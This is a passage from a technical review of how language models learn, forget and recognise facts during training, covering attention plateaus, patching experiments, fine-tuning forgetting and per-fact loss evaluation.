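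Patterns from later checkpoints generally helped the new model learn faster, and most of the improvement came from changes in the reference model's patterns during its plateau. With patterns from after that plateau, the new model had no plateau of its own. Its feed-forward layers could store facts from the start, although it had been trained on no more biographies than an ordinary model at the same point in training.

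Attention patterns from updates 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. By then the reference model had learned to attend to words such as "degree", which reveal the type of answer, and it paid less attention to names. An untrained model spreads its attention roughly evenly, so more of the error reaches the name. In this setting, learning the answer type first therefore slows the learning of facts. The two stages are more closely connected than the difficulty or rarity of facts would suggest.

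The reference model's attention changed as the explanation predicts. When the model predicted the first token of an answer, its attention to the name was low during the first phase and rose throughout the plateau. It had learned within a few hundred updates to gather the parts of the name, so the step it learned late was copying information from the name to the answer. Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements are only correlations. Attention to a token also has no effect if the attention head copies nothing useful from it.

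Patching is stronger evidence because it changes the attention directly, but it replaces the patterns in all layers at once, so it can't show which head matters. The replacement patterns might also contain information about the facts, since a trained model could attend differently to people in its training data. Taking the patterns from a reference model trained on entirely different people would rule this out.

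### A saddle point or too few observations

Zucchet and colleagues consider two possible reasons for the plateau. The model could be near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat, so gradient descent moves slowly even though the model could still reach a lower loss. Or it may need to see several biographies of the same person to discover that the attributes depend on the person. They think the second reason fits better, because the length of the plateau grows almost in proportion to the number of people.

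But a saddle point could also make the plateau grow this way. In the simplified transformer of Nichani and colleagues, the weights take longer to grow from near zero for rarer subjects. Doubling the number of equally common subjects makes each one half as common, so it would roughly double the time. We therefore can't tell from the plateau's length whether a saddle point causes it.

The patching experiment is evidence against the idea that a model must see each person a certain number of times before it can learn anything about them. It is still compatible with the broader idea that the model needs data to learn that names matter, since the borrowed patterns already reflect this.

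Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to frequency, since template words appear far more often than any name. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because patching removed the plateau even though the names were just as rare. But the frequency and attention accounts are compatible, because the equations of Nichani and colleagues multiply frequency by attention, and patching raises only the attention.

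Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out the length of a plateau in a simpler task. The model receives T random vectors of d numbers each. It has to learn that only the last vector matters and how to transform it into the answer. Let w measure how much of the transformation the model has learned, and let a be the extra attention score of the last vector. Near the start of training,

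dw/dt ≈ (1 + a) / (T√d)

da/dt ≈ w / (T√d)

The attention and w both start at zero. The attention cannot change until w has grown a little, but after that each speeds up the other. The loss therefore hardly moves at first and then drops suddenly. The time to escape this plateau is proportional to T√d, apart from a logarithmic factor, so it increases with the text length T. An ordinary two-layer transformer showed similar trends, though its plateau grew less steeply with text length.

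In this task the feed-forward weights begin learning before attention does. The biography experiments seem to show the opposite, since attention to names rose during the plateau while accuracy stayed near zero. Both can be true if the feed-forward layers first learn something too weak to improve the answers but strong enough to guide attention. The toy model also leaves out an important part of the biography results, the shift of attention to words that indicate the answer type, because its attention scores don't depend on the content of the text.

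A plateau of this kind can also occur when the answer is in the text. In *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026), some models spent thousands of updates copying whatever was at a fixed distance from the end, without using the question. The answer was equally likely to be at any of three distances, so this rule was right a third of the time, and in two settings accuracy levelled off within 2% of that limit. Where the retrieval circuit formed quickly, the models never fully adopted the shortcut. A model may therefore spend little time at the no-knowledge baseline if it builds its recall circuit quickly enough.

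### How the mix of people changes the timing

If the same recall circuit works for everyone, a model should be able to build it by training on a few people it sees often. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making the probability that the ith person appears in training proportional to i^(−α). At α = 0 everyone is equally common, and larger values make the distribution more unequal. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. At higher values the plateau grew longer again, probably because the model overfitted to the most common people.

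With α = 0.7, 64,000 people and 16,000 updates, the most common person would appear about 23,000 times and the least common about 10 times, instead of 32 times each. About 12,000 people would appear more than 32 times and the other 52,000 less often. The imbalance helps the model build the circuit but gives it less practice on most of the facts. An unequal distribution is therefore useful mainly when the plateau would otherwise take up much of the training, as it does with many people or few updates.

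A warm-up, which trains the model first on a small group of people and then on everyone equally, avoids much of this trade-off. With 128,000 people, the best reported model trained this way answered 94.9% of the questions correctly. A model trained on only 83,000 people throughout reached 97.7% on those people, which amounts to 63.3% across all 128,000. The warm-up result also makes it less likely that the borrowed attention patterns worked only because they contained facts about particular people, since attention learned on one group evidently helped with others.

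GPT-2 had probably already built a recall circuit in pretraining, before Gong and colleagues fine-tuned it on CounterFact. If so, the time needed to build the circuit does not explain why the model's answers stayed wrong for so long. The model may instead have needed many updates to store so many separate answers at a low learning rate. Wang and colleagues found that a pretrained model learned facts about new people faster than a model starting from random weights.

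*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes related work on how pretrained models learn new facts. A rough circuit forms quickly and changes a great deal at first. Its structure then settles, and further training mainly refines its computations. The middle and deeper layers first develop the ability to extract knowledge from a subject, and the lower layers improve their representations of the knowledge later. This broadly agrees with the idea that a model learns where to find a fact before it stores the fact well, but "circuit" here covers more than attention patterns.

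### Varied sentences and diluted data

Real training data contains far more than biographies. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) varied the share of invented biographies in the training data. At low shares, the number of updates needed to reach a given accuracy grew exponentially or faster with the inverse of the share. If a model only needed a fixed number of biographies per person, halving the share would just double the number of updates. The nearly proportional growth that Zucchet and colleagues found may therefore hold only when a model trains on little besides the facts. One possible reason for the faster growth is that a model with limited memory stores more useful patterns instead of rare facts, as Pan and colleagues argue.

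Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, examined the effect of varied wording in a much smaller setting. They inserted 100 facts, each a pair of tokens, into sequences from ten artificial templates. They varied how many templates each fact appeared in and tested a four-layer transformer on familiar and new combinations of fact and template.

On familiar combinations, every model eventually recalled all the facts, but those trained on more varied data took longer. The variety hardly affected how quickly they learned the statistical patterns of the templates, so it widened the gap between learning those patterns and the facts. On new combinations, the effect depended on how the templates differed. In some cases, models that had seen each fact in very few templates failed no matter how long they trained. More variety worked better with enough training, but a moderate amount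 was better in short runs.

Behnia and colleagues also swapped parts between models trained on varied and less varied data. They traced the failures of factual recall to the embeddings and the output layer together, and improving just one did not help. The slowdown with varied data also came from the output layer and disappeared when they kept that layer fixed. Attention mattered more for getting the template right. These results limit Zucchet and colleagues' explanation based on attention, although a transformer with 32-dimensional vectors and a handful of template tokens may have different bottlenecks from one that processes English sentences.

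### Confident errors about unseen people

During the plateau, a model does not benefit from treating an unfamiliar name differently from a familiar one. Zucchet and colleagues tested a model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. Shortly after the plateau ended, its loss on these people rose above the no-knowledge baseline because it had started to give confident wrong answers.

Suppose a model gives one of 200 equally common universities a probability of 90% and divides the rest evenly among the other 199. If its choice is no better than chance, its average loss is about 7.6 nats, compared with 5.3 if it gave all 200 the same probability.

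These errors may result from the same lookup that produces correct answers. The names come from fixed lists of first, middle and last names, so a new person usually shares part of their name with people in the training data. A feed-forward layer that responds to "Zhu" could partly retrieve the attributes of someone else with that name. Zucchet and colleagues do not establish which known people influence an answer about an unknown one. They found that the model was less confident about people it had not trained on, so its confidence partly indicates whether a person was in the training data.

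### What fine-tuning erases and what it hides

These confident errors also make it harder to add new people later, because the model first has to unlearn its wrong guesses about them. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, it forgot much of what it knew about the original 64,000 within the first few hundred updates, before it had learned much about the new ones. It forgot more when they added more new people.

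The attention patterns, which the researchers first suspected had broken down, stayed very stable. A small network with no attention, trained to associate random vectors, showed much the same losses. They concluded that new facts mainly damage the associations in the feed-forward layers. The problem seems to be unfamiliar people, since fine-tuning on people the model had already seen, though rarely, raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70% without a similar collapse.

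Facts that a model no longer recalls may still be in its weights. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on facts about two groups of 2,000 people. The two groups' answers came from separate halves of each list. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's half. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, partly returned while the model trained only on the new people, and then slowly declined again. The facts that returned must have stayed in the weights during the collapse.

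The collapse happens because all questions about the same attribute are similar, so an update for one person also affects the others. Early in fine-tuning, the vector h of an old fact changes at a rate of roughly

dh/dt ≈ −s δ̄

where s is the similarity between questions and δ̄ is the average error on the new facts. At first these errors all push the model towards the new people's half of the answers, and this shift hides the first group's facts. The error on any single new fact has a weight of only 1/n in its own vector, where n is the number of new facts. The model therefore learns what the new answers have in common before it learns the individual answers, much as in training from scratch.

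Once the model has learned the individual answers, the common shift makes them harder to tell apart. Normalisation layers, which rescale each vector to a fixed length, then cause training to reverse the shift. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

They also tested OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters on CounterFact facts that it already knew. Its recall of these facts fell and then recovered when it trained on invented people, but fell without recovering when it trained on real products and their manufacturers. The type of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the common shift remains useful and training does not reverse it. In both cases, removing the largest singular component from the change in each weight matrix restored recall of most of the old facts, whereas removing a random component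 of the same size made no difference. This fits poorly with Gong and colleagues' view that large components hold specialized knowledge, because here the largest one mostly contained what the new facts had in common.

It is unclear how much of the forgetting in the 2025 experiments by Zucchet and colleagues was permanent. The answers about new people in those experiments came from the same lists as the answers about the original people. When Palit and colleagues used the same lists for both groups, recall declined slowly and steadily, so their explanation does not account for the sudden collapse that Zucchet and colleagues saw. But some of the knowledge survived. The model still answered some questions about the original people correctly after its loss had risen close to the baseline, and in some runs its recall of earlier people later improved without further training on them.

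In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data reduced the final loss of knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop. Wang and colleagues had more success with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about 500 million parameters. When old biographies made up 10% of the data, the model still predicted the first token of the answer correctly for 94% of the old facts, compared with 25% when it trained only on new people. Penalising changes to important weights slowed the forgetting but did not prevent it.

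Developers often don't have the original training data, but a model can generate similar text. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, report that training on such text nearly eliminated forgetting. It was less effective in Wang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen, preserving about 63% to 65% when generated text made up a tenth of the data. Marek and colleagues also found that this method could not protect models already close to their storage capacity, because these had to overwrite old knowledge to learn anything new.

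## Judging what a model knows partway through training

A checkpoint doesn't include a list of the facts a model has learned, and the easiest measures of progress reveal little about them. Fully grammatical answers show that the first stage is over, but the answers can still be false. At epoch 5 of the CounterFact run, every answer passed the grammar check and most were wrong. In pretraining, too, average grammar scores level off long before the model stops learning facts. Average loss looks more promising because training reduces it directly, but models that know very different amounts can have the same average loss.

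### Three models with the same loss

Take the earlier example of a relation with 200 equally common cities as answers, where the no-knowledge baseline is 5.3 nats. Suppose the average loss at some checkpoint is 2.65 nats. The model might know half of the facts perfectly and guess evenly among all 200 cities on the rest:

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5.3 = 2.65

Or it might know none of the facts fully but have narrowed every question down to about 14 cities, because the logarithm of 14.1 is 2.65. (Halving a logarithm is the same as taking a square root, and 14.1 is the square root of 200.)

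A third possibility is that the model makes confident errors, as Zucchet and colleagues found with unfamiliar people. If the model always gives one city a probability of 90% and divides the rest evenly among the other cities, its loss is 0.1 nats when that city is right and 7.6 when it is wrong. An average loss of 2.65 then means the model is right about two-thirds of the time.

| What the model does | Loss on each question | Average loss | Correct answers |
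|---|---|---|---|
| Knows half the facts and guesses evenly on the rest | 0 or 5.3 | 2.65 | 50% |
| Narrows every question down to about 14 cities | 2.65 | 2.65 | 7% |
| Always gives one city 90% | 0.1 or 7.6 | 2.65 | 66% |

To tell these cases apart, an evaluator can look at the loss on each fact separately. In the first and third cases the losses form two clusters, at values that differ between the two cases, and in the second the losses are all the same. This takes no extra computation because, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out, anyone who records an average loss already has the individual losses.

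The loss on a fact means little without the baseline for its particular answer. A simple measure of what the subject's name contributes is

log p(answer given subject and relation) − log p(answer given relation)

where the first probability comes from the model and the second from how common the answer is. In the earlier example where one city is the right answer to half of the questions, a loss of 0.69 nats on that city is no evidence of knowledge, because the model would reach it by ignoring the subject. For one of the 199 rarer cities, a loss of 2.65 means that the model gives the answer about 28 times the probability that the relation alone would justify.

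Averaging also hides when a model learns something. If the loss on each fact drops suddenly, but at a different time for each, the average can fall smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for such drops by grouping training examples whose losses fall at similar times. It also splits each example's loss among different directions of change in the weights, because one example can depend on several skills. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping by the ordinary loss picked out digit positions, while grouping by the split loss also picked out the skill of carrying a digit.

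The loss on a single fact also reflects how well the model has learned the type of answer and how well it has learned the particular answer. The two terms of the loss described earlier measure these separately, so there is no need to analyze the weights.

### When average loss is informative

Average loss can still be useful for comparing models that trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that pretraining loss corresponds to capability if the data stay fixed, even when the models differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. Similarly, in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), which used an artificial task where models had to recall a sequence from earlier in the input, each ability appeared at about the same loss in models of every size.

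An evaluator who has tested one model on a set of facts could therefore use the loss of a second model, trained on the same text, to estimate roughly how many of those facts the second model knows. But the estimate would not show which ones, and it could fail if the data changed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tests and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with lower loss on only 18 of them. Switching the text used to measure loss from web pages to computer code could also reverse which of two training datasets seemed to produce better models. They mostly compared models of different sizes, rather than one model at different points in training.

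A model's answers can keep improving during training after its loss has stopped falling. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model whose results on mathematics, code and specialist questions kept improving long after its pretraining loss levelled off.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

A model that gives the wrong answer may still have learned something about the fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compared recall, where a model produces the answer, with recognition, where it judges whether a proposed answer is right. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and wrote ten differently worded sentences for each. They fine-tuned eight models (from four families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters) on these sentences alone and tested both abilities after every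 epoch.

Models consistently learned to recognize the right cure before they learned to name it. For a time, a model could judge proposed cures with accuracy well above chance but almost never name the right one. This gap usually closed with more training, though the smallest Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end of training. The training loss could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so the loss curve did not show which stage a model had reached.

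Recalling the right answer and rejecting wrong ones may depend on the same stored association. Suppose a model gives the right cure a probability of 10%, one wrong cure 30%, and every other cure less than 1%. It will name the wrong cure, but it could still use these probabilities to reject nearly all the others. Recall is also the harder test, since a guess almost never succeeds. The order in which the two abilities appear is therefore useful for detecting weak knowledge, but it does not show that models store two kinds of knowledge.

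The gap between recall and recognition widened again when Davidson and colleagues trained the models on unrelated facts. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined gradually and levelled off at a higher score. The loss on the original sentences rose as recall collapsed, but it did not show that recognition had survived.

The result of a recognition test depends on which wrong answers it includes. A model that has learned only the answer type can reject "banana" as the capital of France, but not "London". Wrong answers of the right type also vary in how hard they are to reject. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same chart position in a neighbouring week than at rejecting another song from the top ten.

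A model can also accept two incompatible answers. After Davidson and colleagues changed the answers in the training sentences, the models recalled the new answers but still accepted the old ones. Accepting the right answer is therefore weak evidence that a model knows the fact, unless it also rejects incompatible answers.

These experiments used short, clear sentences to add facts to models that had already finished pretraining. No direct test has yet shown whether recognition also comes first when a model learns a fact from ordinary pretraining text. Finished models show a similar gap between recognizing and producing real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones.

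### Weak knowledge as a predictor of learning

Random sampling can also reveal weak knowledge, without offering the model an answer to judge. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, asked Llama 3.1 8B for the identifiers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (a loss of coordination). The model's most probable answer was right for 2.8% of the terms. The researchers then drew 50 random answers for each term and credited the model with "latent knowledge" of the term if at least one was right.

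They fine-tuned the model on all 800 terms for 20 epochs and recorded when it first gave each right answer. The model took 2.9 epochs on average for terms it had latent knowledge of and 11.4 for the others. By the end, it had learned 98.4% of the first group and 69.7% of the second.

To compare the groups, they used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It can account for facts the model still had not learned when training stopped. The hazard ratio for latent knowledge was 2.72 (2.6 in the paper's abstract), meaning that among terms the model had not yet learned, it learned those with latent knowledge at about 2.7 times the rate of otherwise similar ones. This figure is an average because the ratio changed during training.

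Latent knowledge was a strong predictor, but few terms had it. The model learned 71.9% of all the terms, barely more than the share it learned in the group without latent knowledge, so only about 8% of the terms can have had it. For the rest, the test indicates only that learning will probably be slow.

The test would also need adjusting for other kinds of facts. If a model gives the right answer a probability p, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

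1 − (1 − p)^50

Guessing evenly among about 19,000 medical identifiers would succeed for only 0.3% of terms, but guessing evenly among 200 cities would succeed for 22% of questions. A model at the no-knowledge baseline would therefore seem to have latent knowledge of more than a fifth of the city facts. An evaluator who has the weights can avoid this error by calculating p directly and comparing it with the baseline.

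In a second experiment, latent knowledge had no detectable effect on which facts the model lost. The model already knew the identifiers of 43 gene-related terms, and during fine-tuning it got 24 of them wrong at least once. At any given point, terms in the training data were about 90% less likely to go wrong than terms outside it. With only 43 terms, the study could have missed even a fairly large effect of latent knowledge.

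### Facts that fade between checkpoints

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, an early study of how facts fade during pretraining, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training from OLMo checkpoints with invented passages added. In one version, they repeated each passage ten times, 100 updates apart. In another, they used ten different wordings of each passage. After every update, they measured the probability of the right answer, both in the original sentences and in new wordings.

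The log-probability rose soon after each exposure and then fell until the next one. Let ℓ be the log-probability of the answer. The share of the total gain that remains t updates after the last peak is

R(t) = (ℓ at time t − ℓ before training on the fact) / (ℓ at the peak − ℓ before training on the fact)

This share fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of time:

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a log(t₂/t₁)

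For the 7-billion-parameter model, a was between 0.14 and 0.26. If the logarithm is to base 10, which fits the gains that remained after about 1,000 updates, a value of 0.23 means that between 100 and 1,000 updates after the peak, the model loses 23% of the gain. An evaluator could therefore find that a model knows a fact at one checkpoint and not at the next, although nothing in the training data contradicted the fact.

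Chang and colleagues propose that a model can never learn a fact if the gaps between the fact's appearances are long enough for the whole gain to fade. This is plausible, but it is hard to estimate how long the gaps must be. If the straight line started at 100% after one update, the gain would be gone after 10,000 updates with a = 0.25, but after 100,000 with a = 0.20. Related facts in real training data could also slow the decline.

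In a comparison of models trained on 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, later checkpoints did not gain significantly more from each exposure to a fact than earlier ones. This suggests that a later checkpoint knows more because it has seen more facts more often, not because it has become better at learning them.

For natural text, *LMEnt* provides the most detailed record of when a fact appears in a model's training data. It trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia and linked names, descriptions and pronouns to database entries, so a passage that calls the Buffalo Bills "the team" still counts as a mention of them. The number of passages mentioning both a question's subject and its answer predicted accuracy better than the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page.

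But frequency alone did not determine which facts the model learned, since it learned some rare facts and forgot some very common ones. The timing of the passages also mattered. Among facts of similar frequency, the model learned the largest share in the last 20,000 updates, even though the learning rate was lowest then. The peak also varied by relation, falling between 80,000 and 100,000 updates for countries and between 60,000 and 80,000 for religions.

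This may be consistent with the finding that later checkpoints gain no more from each exposure than earlier ones. Suppose each exposure triples the probability of the right answer, from 1% to 3%, then 9%, then 27%. The gains in log-probability are equal, but perhaps only the last makes the right answer the most probable. *LMEnt* counts a fact as learned only when the model answers correctly, so it would record all the progress at the last exposure. It also tests facts soon after the model trains on text that mentions them, so some of the late gains might have faded with further training.

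The wording of a passage may also matter. For facts that appeared often, correct answers were associated with a slightly larger share of passages that named both the subject and the answer, rather than using a pronoun or a description. This is only a correlation, but it is another reason why counting mentions is not enough to tell whether a model knows a fact.

Some answers switched repeatedly between right and wrong. The researchers counted these switches across six checkpoints, 100,000 updates apart, and then tested how easily a false statement could override the final model's answer. For example, they put "The capital of France is Rome" before a question about that capital. The more often an answer had switched, the more often the model repeated the false statement's answer. An evaluator with only one checkpoint could use the same test to estimate roughly which answers are unstable.

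### Forecasting the next ability

Hu and colleagues trained a small network to forecast a language model's later test scores from the first 20% of the model's training run. The network used the scores so far and the probabilities the language model gave to 256,000 individual tokens. Across 66 tests, its forecasts for the rest of the run were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. A standard method that predicts scores from average loss was off by 3.6 points, even though it used the true future loss.

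A second version of the network received average probabilities instead of individual ones. On eight of the ten tests reported separately, it did worse than a version with no information about the loss. This second version also averaged over time, so its simple design may explain part of the difference. Individual probabilities hardly helped on MMLU, a set of exam questions about academic subjects, where the error was 2.0 points with them and 2.1 without any loss information. The method works well for overall scores, but these results give little reason to expect it to predict accurately when a model will learn a particular fact.

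Changes inside a network can signal a new ability earlier than the training loss does. Howe (*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, 2026) studied when small transformers learn to continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed the last time. This ability depends on an attention head that looks at the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds, and copying appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 updates. The attention head formed about 975 updates earlier, and its timing predicted the order in which the models learned to copy almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A threshold on the training loss predicted the order equally well, but typically only 50 updates in advance, when the change was already under way.

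The forecast depended on the training conditions, since halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the warning time. Howe then tried a proportional rule, in which copying appears after about 1.19 times as many updates as the head takes to form. A range based on this rule correctly predicted when copying would appear in all five models trained with another learning rate.

The warning could also be false. In an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful even without copying, the head formed in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning to copy. Howe removed these false alarms by combining the head with an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour. The paper has a single author, and it tests only one ability in small models, so its numbers may not hold for large ones.

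A similar warning for facts might come from attention to the subject's name, which rose during the plateau in the biography experiments. At best, it would show when a model is about to start learning facts about people in general. It could also give false alarms, since attending to names is useful for other tasks, such as tracking characters in a story.

Chance limits how accurate a forecast based on a single training run can be. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared ten Pythia runs with different starting weights at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They tested the models on a prompt that required repeating part of a sequence. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to do this, but at different points in training, and some of the smaller models never did.

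Baherwani and colleagues also copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that gave the right answer into the checkpoint before it. This closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints in the probability of the right answer, so the earlier checkpoint lacked little besides the right attention patterns. The same method could show whether a model has stored a fact but cannot yet retrieve it. However, it requires a later checkpoint that answers correctly, so it can't explain an error that the latest checkpoint still makes.

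### What to measure, in order

An evaluator could begin with the first term of the loss, which shows how much probability the model gives to answers of the right type. If this probability is low, the model may not have learned the answer type, or it may be predicting something other than an answer at that point in the sentence. Adding a few completed examples to the prompt would help distinguish these cases. A high probability shows that the questions elicit the right type of answer, but not whether the model has learned which answer is correct.

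The evaluator next measures the loss on each fact, using several wordings. They can estimate the baseline by putting other subjects into the same prompt. If the model gives the answer "Beijing" a probability of 7% when the subject is Wellington, and also 7% for most other cities, it is not using the name. If the probability is much higher for Wellington, the model associates the two cities, perhaps only because they often appear together. Asking another question about Wellington that also has a city as its answer would show whether the model favours Beijing there too.

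Questions about invented subjects can help check whether a model's confidence reflects knowledge. A model that assigns 90% probability to one city as the twin of a town that doesn't exist may be just as confident in a wrong answer about Wellington. For facts the model failed to recall, the evaluator can then test recognition by offering the right answer alongside wrong answers of the same type. This can detect weaker knowledge, but a model that passes may still answer incorrectly when a user asks an open question.

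If other checkpoints are available, repeating the tests on them shows which answers are stable. The best checkpoints for testing a fact come well after the last training passage about it, because a gain measured soon after such a passage may fade. Choosing them requires knowing the order of the training data, which developers rarely publish.

Forecasts should come last, because they rely on all the other measurements. For an individual fact, the best starting point is probably the current probability of the right answer, together with how often the fact will appear in the remaining training data. An evaluator who doesn't know what that data will contain can identify facts the model is close to learning, but can't tell whether the model will learn them.
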